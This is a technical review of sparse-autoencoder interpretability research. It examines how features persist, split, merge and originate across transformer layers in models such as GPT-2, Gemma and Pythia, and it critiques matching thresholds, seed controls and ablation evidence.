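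Balagansky and colleagues measured how long features last in Gemma 2 2B by comparing their descriptions. They matched features in layers 10, 12 and 20 with features in every later layer and averaged the language-model judge's labels, counting "same" as 3, "maybe" as 2 and "different" as 1. The average score fell gradually with distance, but they considered it significant for about five layers. A typical feature doesn't necessarily last that long, because an average of 2 could come from pairs that are all "maybe" or from an even mixture of "same" and "different". Layer 20 also has only five layers after it, so the comparison couldn't have detected a longer lifespan there.

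They matched distant layers both directly and by chaining the one-layer matchings together. Chaining gave adequate results for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from direct matching as the layers got farther apart, as we would expect if errors accumulate. If 90% of the matches at each step were correct, and one error were enough to lose the feature, only 59% of chains would still be correct after five steps. Chaining can therefore make features look shorter-lived than they are. The choice of matching method also matters more when layers are far apart. Cao and colleagues, who matched layer 0 of GPT-2 with layer 11, report that the alternatives to optimal transport were less accurate across many layers.

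### The effect of the measure

The two GPT-2 rows in the table come from the same public set of SAEs, so the gap between them is due to their different measures and thresholds. In later layers, 30–40% of latents have no match when compared by direction with a lenient threshold, and up to 80% have none when compared by activations with a strict one.

The two measures also place the losses at different layers. The sharpest break is between layers 0 and 1 when measured by direction, but turnover is highest in the later layers when measured by correlation. The "panic" latent has a correlation of 0.97 across the first step. The first of these SAEs takes the residual stream as input before any layer has added to it, when the vector depends only on the token and its position. If the first layer gives most tokens a new direction but keeps them distinguishable, a latent for one word will still be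 active on that word but fail a comparison of directions.

In Geneformer, the gap between measures is wider. Kendiukhov also looked for latents that are active together across five or six layers, and counted two latents as linked if they were active together more than eight times as often as chance would predict. By this measure, 97.4–99.8% of latents had a link, while only 2–3% match in direction. Kendiukhov concludes that information flows between layers through largely different sets of latents. That may be right, but the criterion is easy to meet. An average latent is active at 32/4,608, or 0.7%, of positions. It counts as linked if just one of thousands of candidates is active at about 6% of the positions where it is active, which is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.95.

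### The missing control: two SAEs for one layer

A latent without a match in the next layer is evidence of a change in the model only if a second SAE trained on the *same* layer would have found it again. None of the counts in the table includes this control.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured for several SAEs how many features recur when only the random seed for the initial weights changes. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted two latents as the same feature if the best one-to-one matching of the encoders and that of the decoders both paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met these conditions. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share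 was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but the second SAE had no similar latent.

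For the residual stream, the best evidence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, by a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. This is much better than 42%, but the dictionary is half the size, the test ignores the encoder, and the model and location differ. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Most latents fall near one of these extremes. The shares depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

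| SAE type | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 0.902 |

In TopK SAEs, increasing the number of active latents per token improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A cross-layer match rate from SAEs with almost no stable latents would be meaningless. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries also overlap less between seeds, while longer training increases the overlap.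 Even so, Gerasimov and colleagues report that about 8% of latents in GPT-2 were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

Dictionary size, sparsity, SAE type and training length make cross-layer match rates differ between studies, but they also change how well an SAE matches a copy of itself. Some of the spread in the first table may therefore come from differences between the SAEs rather than between the models.

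### What a match rate can mean

The seed control limits what we can infer from a cross-layer match rate. Let s be the share of latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained on the same layer with a new seed, m the share that have a match in the next layer's SAE, and p the share whose features really persist, which we want to estimate. If the next layer changed nothing, every feature would persist (p = 1). But its SAE, if trained with a different seed, would be equivalent to a retraining on the same layer, so m would be only about s.

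In general, a latent has a match only if its feature persists and the second SAE also picks it out again. So p is at least m. The latents that persist without a match are among those that fail to reappear, whose share is 1 − s. This gives

$$m \;\le\; p \;\le\; m + (1 - s)$$

The same match rate can correspond to very different levels of persistence, depending on the share of latents that are reproducible (s). If persistence and reproducibility were independent, the share of features that persist (p) would be m/s, where m is the share of latents that match in the next layer. If m is 40% and s is 0.42, as in Pythia's MLP, independence gives a p of 95%, but without that assumption p could be anywhere from 40% to 98%. With the same m and an s of 0.75, as in GPT-2's layer 7, independence gives 53%, and the possible range narrows to 40–65%.

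The bounds assume that s comes from SAEs of the same kind, with the same test and threshold, and that latents rarely match by accident. Accidental matches should be rare at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. For a given direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 24,576 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Cho and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 is less safe, because real latents with related meanings lie closer together than random directions.

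For GPT-2 Small, the bounds suggest that some of the turnover is real. The public SAEs for this model are ReLU SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of the latents in such SAEs reappeared with a new seed. If the same holds here, s is at least 0.9. In the later layers, 60–70% of latents have a match even at the lenient threshold of 0.3, which would then imply that at most 70–80% keep their direction from one layer to the next and at least a fifth lose it. Seed differences are also unlikely to explain the rise in turnover towards the end of the model, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2's latents become more reproducible with depth. The figures of 50% and 80% can't be corrected in the same way, because the seed rate at a Pearson correlation of 0.95 is unknown.

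Geneformer's 2–3% tells us very little about persistence until someone retrains one of its SAEs to measure s. If s were 0.75, at most 28% of its features could persist, which would make the model very unlike GPT-2. The SAEs' small dictionary and limit of 32 active latents both make a high s more likely. But Kendiukhov trained each SAE on five passes over a million positions, or about 1,200 updates, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' standard SAEs received about 120,000. Five million samples is half the smallest amount Gerasimov and colleagues used when they tested the effect of training length, and reproducibility in that test was worst with the least training.

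Gemma 2 raises the opposite problem. Google DeepMind initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same random seed, according to Paulo and Belrose, who learned this from the company's interpretability team. They think the positive results of SAE Match likely depend on it. With a shared seed, m can exceed s, so the upper bound no longer holds. The shared seed would also help explain why fewer than 5% of latents lack a match in Gemma's later layers. If the features persist, a shared seed removes noise from the comparison, because SAEs that start from the same point are more likely to divide the features up in the same way. But two latents could also match because they started in the same place and moved little during training.

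One result suggests that this effect is limited. Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by their original position in the list and got a high error. If the starting point largely determined where a latent ended up, latent 500 in one layer would usually match latent 500 in the next. Their five-layer estimate still needs to be repeated with independent seeds. Agreement between descriptions can't replace that test, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high description scores, although hardly any of their latents were reproducible.

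A better measure would count only stable latents, those that reappear across seeds, because an unstable latent will usually fail to match in the next layer whether or not its feature persists. In GPT-2, most matches between adjacent layers are among stable latents. Finding stable latents doesn't have to require many training runs. *Neighbor Crowding* used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents are stable, and a random stable latent scored higher than a random unstable one about 87% of the time (an AUROC of 0.869).

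### When a latent vanishes

Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that seem to disappear remain in the next layer's reconstruction error. They took latents with no close counterpart in the next layer and projected that layer's error onto each latent's decoder direction. If the error contained the feature, the projection should grow with the latent's activation. They saw no evidence of this and concluded that the features probably no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

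But the next SAE may also cover the same directions with a different set of latents, leaving nothing in the error. This happens even between SAEs for the same layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy a smaller subspace than stable ones, and that this subspace is similar from seed to seed even though the latents in it are not. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in directions spread across 32 dimensions and another 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, and which one the SAE learns depends on the seed.

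The same may be true between layers. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main dimensions of adjacent SAEs' decoders on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). From layer 1 onwards the alignment was above 0.9, although about a third of individual latents in the later layers had no match. So the space that the latents occupy persists more than the individual latents do. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the alignment averaged only 0.51 from layer 5 onwards, while nearly all individual latents had matches, perhaps because of the shared seed and the low threshold.

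Matched features may not have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report what share of matched pairs also have matching effects on the output when ablated. In DINOv2, an image model, this share rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Which features last longest

Features for particular words, especially names, are the most persistent found so far. Cho and colleagues compared latents that respond to a single word and its variants with all others in GPT-2 Small. Between layers 0 and 1, the similarity of a single-word latent to its match was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, against 4.0 for other latents. The most persistent pairs, at more than 50 standard deviations, were overwhelmingly for proper names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Their descriptions were also very similar (0.68 on average, against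 0.16 for pairs below 5 standard deviations), perhaps partly because names are easy to describe. Two descriptions of a latent for "Cruz" will both contain "Cruz", whereas two accurate descriptions of an abstract feature may share few words.

Fragments of words, punctuation and formatting are at the other end of the range, and are typical of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be unstable. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1% and 32.0%. This fits with the persistence of names, because Cho and colleagues count only complete words as single-word features, and single words are also common among the stable latents. Unstable latents are also active on fewer tokens, 0.18% on average against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than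 removing a quarter as many stable ones. It is unclear whether the features behind unstable latents last for only a few layers, since SAEs can't find these features reliably even within one layer.

In Geneformer, the persistent latents have the least recognisable content. Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that activate each latent most strongly share a known biological function. Of the latents from layer 0 that lasted three layers or fewer, 59.6% passed. Of the 1.8% that lasted longer, only 3.7% passed, or about three latents out of 83. Kendiukhov infers that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The persistent latents may instead each respond to one gene, as the persistent latents in GPT-2 respond to one name. The other 19 genes on such a latent's list would then be largely arbitrary, so the latent would fail the test even if its meaning were clear.

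## Where does a feature in a given layer come from?

A feature that first appears in a layer must come from that layer's attention or MLP sublayer, because the residual stream leaving the layer is the sum of the stream that entered it, the attention output and the MLP output. Laptev and colleagues look for each latent's origin among these three terms. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 2B.

### Four possible origins

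For each latent, Laptev and colleagues use top-1 matching to find its closest counterpart in each of the previous stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They classify each of the three cosine similarities as high or low using that layer's threshold, and the combination suggests where the latent came from.

| Score for the previous stream | Scores for MLP and attention | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
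| High | Both low | Passed through unchanged |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a sublayer added to an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a sublayer created it |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by any single match |

To build a flow graph, Laptev and colleagues take the latent's best match in the previous stream, compute the three scores for that match, and repeat this back to layer 0. They also attach any MLP or attention latents that score high enough. They link only adjacent layers because meanings change too much across many layers for direct matching to work well.

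### A particle-physics latent traced back from layer 24

Their main example starts from latent 14548 in the residual stream after layer 24. Its description is about particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and forces. The table shows part of its flow graph, with shortened descriptions. MLP latents appear only if their cosine similarity is above 0.25.

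| Layer | Residual stream latent | MLP latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in families | Punctuation, especially quotation marks |
| 1 | Metaphors and scientific terms for variables | Astronomical phenomena |
| 4 | Particle physics | – |
| 5 | Numbers and symbols in mathematics or data | – |
| 6 | Dark matter detection | – |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
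| 11 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons | – |
| 17 | Gauge bosons (particles that carry forces) | Gauge theories |
| 20 | Particle physics and the Standard Model | Quantum mechanics |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model | Theoretical physics |

From layer 7 onwards, every residual stream latent in the graph is about fundamental physics, but the emphasis moves from measurement to theory. Laptev and colleagues think two MLP writes contributed to this. In layer 7, the latent scores 0.82 for the MLP and only 0.30 for the previous stream, where its best match is the dark matter latent. In layer 17, the scores are 0.79 and 0.48.

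Laptev and colleagues call both latents processed, but the one in layer 7 could just as well be newborn, since its score for the previous stream is 0.30. When they built graphs for steering, they cut them wherever this score fell below 0.5. The same rule would remove everything before layer 17 from the particle-physics graph. How far back a feature can be traced therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

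The earliest layers of the graph are probably not part of the feature's history. Top-1 matching always returns a match, even when the two features have no evident connection, as with neglect in families and particle physics.

### Origins by layer

The three scores depend only on the SAEs' weights, so they give each latent a single origin, but a latent's activity may have different sources on different tokens. Laptev and colleagues therefore also sorted active latents by which of their best matches in the previous stream, the MLP output and the attention output were active on the same token. If none was, they classed the latent as coming "from nowhere". They used 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code) and five random tokens from each sample.

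"From nowhere" was the largest group overall, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic activations or matching errors. The mix of groups changed with depth:

- In layers 0–5, the origins were the most uncertain.
- In layers 6–15, the proportions were fairly stable.
- In layers 16–25, latents with only a residual stream match became more common. Those with only an MLP match peaked around layer 18 and then declined.

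The last of these trends suggests that Gemma's late layers create fewer new features. The trend is consistent with the high match rates between those layers, but the two results aren't independent evidence because both rely on Gemma Scope SAEs that started from the same random seed.

Attention seems to create few features in Gemma, but this may be an artifact, as Laptev and colleagues suspect that they didn't train their own attention SAEs well enough. With the public Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, latents with an attention match were common. In both models, latents with only a residual stream match became more common towards the end of the model.

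The same latent often changed groups between tokens. Latents with only an attention match on one token had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group with both an attention and a residual stream match. Describing the origin of a latent's activity on a particular token is therefore safer than assigning the latent a single origin.

These groups can also be used to check the cosine scores. If decoder similarity indicates a real connection, latents whose MLP match is active should have different MLP scores from latents whose MLP match is inactive. Laptev and colleagues generally found such differences. Latents with only an MLP match and latents with both an MLP and an attention match had significantly different attention scores in 100% of tests across layers and datasets, but significantly different residual stream scores in only 67%. However, with thousands of latents per layer, even a small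 difference can be statistically significant.

### Removing the predecessor

To test whether these matches are causal, Laptev and colleagues removed the matched predecessor and checked whether the target latent switched off. If the predecessor has activation a and decoder direction v, they change the vector that contains it from h to

$$h + (r - 1)\,a\,v$$

Setting r to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the predecessor's contribution. The change was made wherever the predecessor was located (the previous residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output), and only at the token where the target feature was active.

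The experiment used 35 web texts, five tokens per text, and up to 25 active latents per token in each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106 target latents. For each target with an active predecessor, Laptev and colleagues recorded whether the target switched off and by what fraction its activation fell. They chose the predecessor in four ways: the most similar latent, the partner in a one-to-one matching, the five most similar latents together, or one of those five at random.

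Removing the most similar latent worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. So a higher cosine similarity does indicate a stronger causal link, even among latents that are all fairly similar to the target. The results also differed by group:

- When the only active predecessor was in the MLP or attention output, removing the best match worked about as well as removing the top five.
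- When several predecessors were active, removing one of them weakened the target less than when it was the only one. In most of these cases, all of them had to go before the target switched off.
- When the target had a residual stream predecessor and one in a sublayer, removing the residual stream one was about as likely to switch off the sublayer's latent as the target. The sublayer had apparently been reading the latent that they removed.

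The target often stayed active when none of its matches was still active. The success rate also excludes every latent "from nowhere", the largest group, because these latents had no predecessor to remove. It therefore measures how reliable the links in a flow graph are, not what share of all causal links the graph contains.

One reason for the failures is that the information has other routes to the target. Attention can bring it from other tokens, where the predecessor is still in place, and the MLP can compute it from other latents. Another reason is the target's threshold. Let e be the target's encoder direction. Ignoring any response from the sublayers, removing the predecessor lowers the target's input by

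$$a\,(e \cdot v)$$

Suppose the target has an input of 12 and a threshold of 5, and the predecessor has an activation of 6. If e · v = 0.9, removing the predecessor lowers the input by 5.4 to 6.6. The target loses 45% of its activation but stays on.

The formula also shows a problem with the cosine scores, which is that the flow graph compares decoder directions, while whether a latent switches on depends on its encoder direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder as reading from the stream and the decoder as writing to it. They found that a latent's two directions averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was much lower than in Gemma at every depth.

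A cosine similarity of 0.8 between a target's encoder and decoder directions still allows large errors when one is used in place of the other. If a predecessor has a similarity of 0.9 with the target's decoder direction, its similarity with the encoder direction can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. A predecessor perpendicular to the decoder direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with the encoder direction. In early layers, where the encoder and decoder directions have a similarity of only 0.55, this limit rises to 0.84. A latent can therefore help activate a target even if their decoder directions are perpendicular.

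An alternative is to multiply the decoder directions of one layer by the encoder directions of the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) use this product to measure links between adjacent layers in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They point out that it shows only potential linear coupling, since it ignores biases and which latents are active on a given input. It also can't detect cases where two latents activate a third only in combination.

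### Latents that work in combination

Droste and colleagues look for such combinations with what they call a transition atlas. Each entry is a triple consisting of a state latent s in the stream before a layer, an MLP latent u in that layer's MLP output, and a target latent t in the stream after the layer. With z for the target's activation, the interaction score is

$$I = \frac{E[z \mid s, u] - E[z \mid s] - E[z \mid u] + E[z]}{\text{std}(z)}$$

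where E[z | s, u] is the target's average activation on tokens where both s and u are active, and the other averages work the same way. The score is high if the target is more active when s and u occur together than their separate averages would predict.

To test a triple, Droste and colleagues take the tokens where both s and u are active, remove u's contribution from the MLP output, and encode the resulting stream again. If the target's new activation is z̃, the ablation score is

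$$A_z = \frac{E[z \mid s, u] - E[\tilde z \mid s, u]}{\text{std}(z)}$$

They count an effect as strong if this score is at least 2 in either direction.

In a small example with invented numbers, the state latent has the direction (1, 0, 0), the MLP latent (0, 1, 0) and the target latent (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The target's cosine similarity with each of the other two is 0.67. The target has the same encoder and decoder direction, and it is active if its input exceeds a threshold of 3. The example has four equally common kinds of token.

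| Activation of s | Activation of u | Target's input | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The target's average activation is 4 when both latents are active, 2 over all tokens where s is active, 2 over all tokens where u is active, and 1 overall. Its standard deviation is 1.73, so the interaction score is (4 − 2 − 2 + 1)/1.73 = 0.58. Without the threshold, the target's activations would be 0, 2, 2 and 4. The two latents' contributions would then add, and the score would be 0 because 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0.

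If we remove u from the last kind of token, the target's input falls from 4 to 2 and the target switches off. The ablation score is (4 − 0)/1.73 = 2.3, a strong effect. But a search for cosine similarities of at least 0.7 would find neither link.

Low similarities are expected when several latents contribute to a target. If n perpendicular latents contribute equally to a target's direction, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with it. That is 0.71 for two latents, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. A threshold of 0.7 therefore mostly selects targets with a single dominant source.

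Droste and colleagues built their main atlas for layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, using SAEs they trained themselves. Testing every possible triple would take far too long, so for each token they kept only the triples with the largest product of the activation of s, the activation of u, and how much the MLP changed the target. This left 199 million candidates from 20 million tokens. They reduced these candidates to 262,735 by removing rare combinations and pruning further. They repeated the procedure for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

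| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the atlas | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

"Both cosines" refers to the target's decoder similarity with the state latent and with the MLP latent. In Pythia, a search based on either similarity would miss most of the strong effects, even with a threshold of 0.4. In Gemma, it would miss a much smaller share. Droste and colleagues tested only the top of the Gemma ranking, so the difference may come from the selection of triples as well as from the models and SAEs.

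### What a high or low cosine tells us

A high cosine similarity is still good evidence of a direct write. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples with an MLP–target similarity of at least 0.7 had a strong effect (2,254 of 3,211), compared with 13.8% of all other triples. But these 2,254 triples make up only 6% of all the strong effects, so decoder similarity has high precision but low recall.

The 88.0% figure exaggerates the problem for flow graphs in some respects, because Laptev and colleagues kept MLP latents with much lower similarities, down to 0.25 in the particle-physics graph and 0.15 in the steering graphs. But they recorded only the best match for each target, so lower thresholds don't help when several MLP latents contribute.

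Moreover, the ablation test removes only the MLP latent, never the state latent, so there is little reason to expect the state latent's similarity to the target to predict the result. In Gemma, the 30,000 triples with the highest state–target similarity included 13.8% of the strong effects. A random selection of the same size would have included about 13%, if the triples came from the full atlas of 231,198. By contrast, the 30,000 triples with the highest MLP–target similarity included 68.2%. These percentages don't count separate links, because one strong link between an MLP latent and a target can appear in many triples, once for each state latent that is often active at the same time.

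A fairly small drop in a latent's activation can also count as a strong effect. In Pythia, each SAE has 33,024 latents, of which 100 are active per token, so an average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens. If such a latent has the same activation whenever it is active, its standard deviation over all tokens is only about 5.5% of that activation. A drop of 11%, or two standard deviations, would then count as strong, whereas Laptev and colleagues counted a success only if the target switched off completely.

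Some of the effects may come from the SAEs rather than the model. The Pythia SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for adjacent layers of small Pythia models. This changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases, and the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, which don't fix the number of active latents, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

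A small change in the stream can therefore push a TopK latent out of the selection, which abruptly sets its activation to zero. Li also found that the decoded contributions of the entering and leaving latents were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the stream, and that a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some of the strong effects in Pythia could be artifacts of this selection. It is unclear how many, because the SAEs of Droste and colleagues have more active latents per token than Li's, and they removed MLP latents instead of residual stream latents.

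Low similarity between two latents is still not evidence that they are unconnected. Droste and colleagues also removed state latents and measured the effect on MLP latents for the 4,096 pairs that ranked highest in their atlas. The effect was strong in 91.9% of cases. These pairs are not a random sample, but the result shows that a state latent can act on a target indirectly, by causing the MLP to write it. The state latent and the target may then have perpendicular directions.

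When a feature is called "newborn" because it has a low score for the previous stream and a high one for the MLP, the scores suggest that the MLP wrote the feature's direction, but they don't show which earlier features the MLP computed it from. A flow graph is therefore better at showing where a direction was first written than what caused the write. For example, the MLP latent in layer 7 of the particle-physics graph may depend on several latents in layer 6 that the graph doesn't include.

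### Steering with flow graphs

Flow graphs can also help choose which latents to change when steering a model. Laptev and colleagues tried to keep Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about theoretical physics. They started with ten latents related to the topic, used flow graphs to find related latents in other layers, and weakened them while the model generated text. GPT-4o mini rated how much the text was about the topic and how coherent it was. Weakening latents in many layers gave a better combined score than weakening only the original ten or only the latents in one layer. When they instead tried to make the model write about a topic, changing latents in several layers usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

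In earlier research, strongly activating a latent for London in layer 12 made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The latent's flow graph, which shows fashion-related matches in earlier layers, may explain this strange result. That fits the idea that the latent's direction also carries a meaning from those layers, but Laptev and colleagues found the connection only after the steering result was known.

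Better steering doesn't prove that the links are causal, because acting on more layers might help even if the links were wrong. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these two explanations. Its graphs link two latents if both activate above 1.5 on the same input and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. For Gemma 2 2B, the links connect layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 rather than adjacent layers. To find the links specific to a behaviour, CircuitSteer compares how often each link occurs in prompts with and without the behaviour, and keeps the top 30. It then averages the decoder directions of the linked latents in each layer and adds a multiple of this average to the stream.

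Saadatinia and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to test which parts matter. The table shows the reduction in toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). A dash means the text fell outside their limits for fluency.

| Variant | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
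| No cosine condition | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links between opposed directions | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| One layer only | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| Random projection instead of an SAE | – | 0.062 | – | – |

The cosine condition helped in three of the four cases, while using several layers helped in only two. For sycophancy in Llama, a single layer did clearly better than the full method. Saadatinia and colleagues also applied an older steering method to the same layers as CircuitSteer. This method adds the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. It didn't benefit from the extra layers and made the text much less fluent, so the number of layers alone can't explain CircuitSteer's results.

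These tests concern the steering vectors as a whole. Saadatinia and colleagues describe the links as approximations of causal influence and don't claim that any single link is causal. Testing a single link would require removing the earlier latent and measuring the later one, as Laptev and colleagues did for adjacent layers.

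## How do features split, merge and get computed again?

A flow graph traces each latent back to its single best match in the previous stream. Splitting, merging and re-derivation (computing a feature again) don't fit this single-match model. The table shows what we would expect to observe in each case. Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating the earlier latent that also activate the later one, and necessity is the share of tokens activating the later latent that also activate the earlier one.

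| Change | Decoder directions | Activations | Effect of ablating an earlier latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The broad latent is close to each narrow one | Necessity near 1, sufficiency below 1 | All the narrow latents weaken |
| Merge | The broad latent may be close to none of the narrow ones | Sufficiency near 1, necessity below 1 | The broad latent weakens, but only on the ablated latent's tokens |
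| Re-derivation | The later latent has a match in the previous stream and another in a sublayer's output | Both near 1 | The later latent stays active, perhaps more weakly |

### A split and a merge in three dimensions

Suppose a latent in layer 5 responds to the word "spring". It has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 4. Layer 6 then adds 3 units of a "season" direction (0, 1, 0) or a "coil" direction (0, 0, 1), depending on which meaning fits the context.

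| Phrase | Stream after layer 5 | Stream after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| "early spring" | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| "last spring" | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| "steel spring" | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 3) |
| "mattress spring" | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 3) |

An SAE for layer 6 can represent these vectors with one latent for each meaning, with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) and an activation of 5 each. Each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old latent, a necessity of 2/2 and a sufficiency of 2/4, so the feature has split. An SAE with the three latents (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would reconstruct the same vectors equally well. In that dictionary, "spring" passes through unchanged and two newborn features appear. For each token, the first dictionary needs one active latent instead of two, and its activations add up to 5 instead of 7, so training for sparsity favours the split.

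Merging is harder for a transformer, because a layer can only add to the stream. Suppose layer 5 has latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each has an activation of 3 on its own token. Layer 6 then adds 4 units of a "weekday" direction (0, 0, 1) to both tokens, so the stream is (3, 0, 4) on "Monday" and (0, 3, 4) on "Tuesday". The model has gained an abstract feature but kept the two specific ones. For a true merge, layer 6 would also have to cancel the old directions, leaving (0, 0, 4) on both tokens. The "weekday" latent would then have a sufficiency of 1, a necessity of 1/2 and a cosine similarity of 0 with each of the old latents. The layer 6 SAE might show the same pattern without any cancelling if it had no latents for the separate days and left them in its reconstruction error.

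### Gates and specialisation in GPT-2 Small

Balcells and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for latents that combine two earlier latents like a logic gate. They interpreted a later latent as an approximate AND gate if exactly two of its earlier neighbours had a necessity of at least 0.999, and as an approximate OR gate if exactly two had a sufficiency of at least 0.999.

| Type | Earlier latents | Later latent |
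|---|---|---|
| AND | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia, and people in legal matters | Estonia |
| AND | Animals, especially sheep; the word "Lamb" next to a particular suffix | Lamb |
| OR | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |
| OR | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | The word "currently" |

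A necessity of 0.999 for each neighbour means that both earlier latents are active on at least 99.8% of the later latent's tokens. But an AND gate must also switch on whenever both inputs are present, and necessity doesn't measure that. If the two earlier latents were active together on 1,000 tokens and the later one on only 10 of these, both necessities would still be 1. In the Estonia example, one of the inputs already responds to Estonia, so the later latent may be a narrower version of that input rather than a combination of two ideas. The lamb example looks more like a real combination.

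Sufficiency, conversely, doesn't show whether the later latent is also active elsewhere. Still, the "Life" example makes sense as a merge. Its two inputs are in layer 0, where the SAE is applied to the stream before any layer has added context, so they are probably latents for two different tokens, "Life" with and without a leading space, which would be useful for the model to treat alike. Confirming a gate would require ablating its inputs separately and together. Balcells and colleagues ablated single latents from randomly sampled pairs, which doesn't test the gates.

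Lindsey and colleagues found similar combinations with a method that shows more directly how an MLP computes them. They trained one dictionary on both the stream that enters an MLP and the MLP's output. Each latent's encoder takes only the stream before the MLP as input, so the product of its encoder direction with the other latents' decoder directions shows which of them feed it. One latent in the MLP's output was active on words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to one of these words in particular contexts. They often saw abstract latents with specific inputs, though they describe this as anecdotal. Because both sides share a dictionary, the pattern can't come from a mismatch between two separately trained SAEs.

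Balcells and colleagues also found the reverse, general latents that give way to specific ones. They used community detection algorithms to find densely connected groups in the graph of similarities between latents. In one group, a latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a latent in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. In another, a layer 5 latent for "special" in several contexts leads to a layer 7 latent for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officers. Other groups were simple chains of pass-through latents. One group combined two names, "Allen" and "Adams", so latents in the same group don't necessarily share a meaning.

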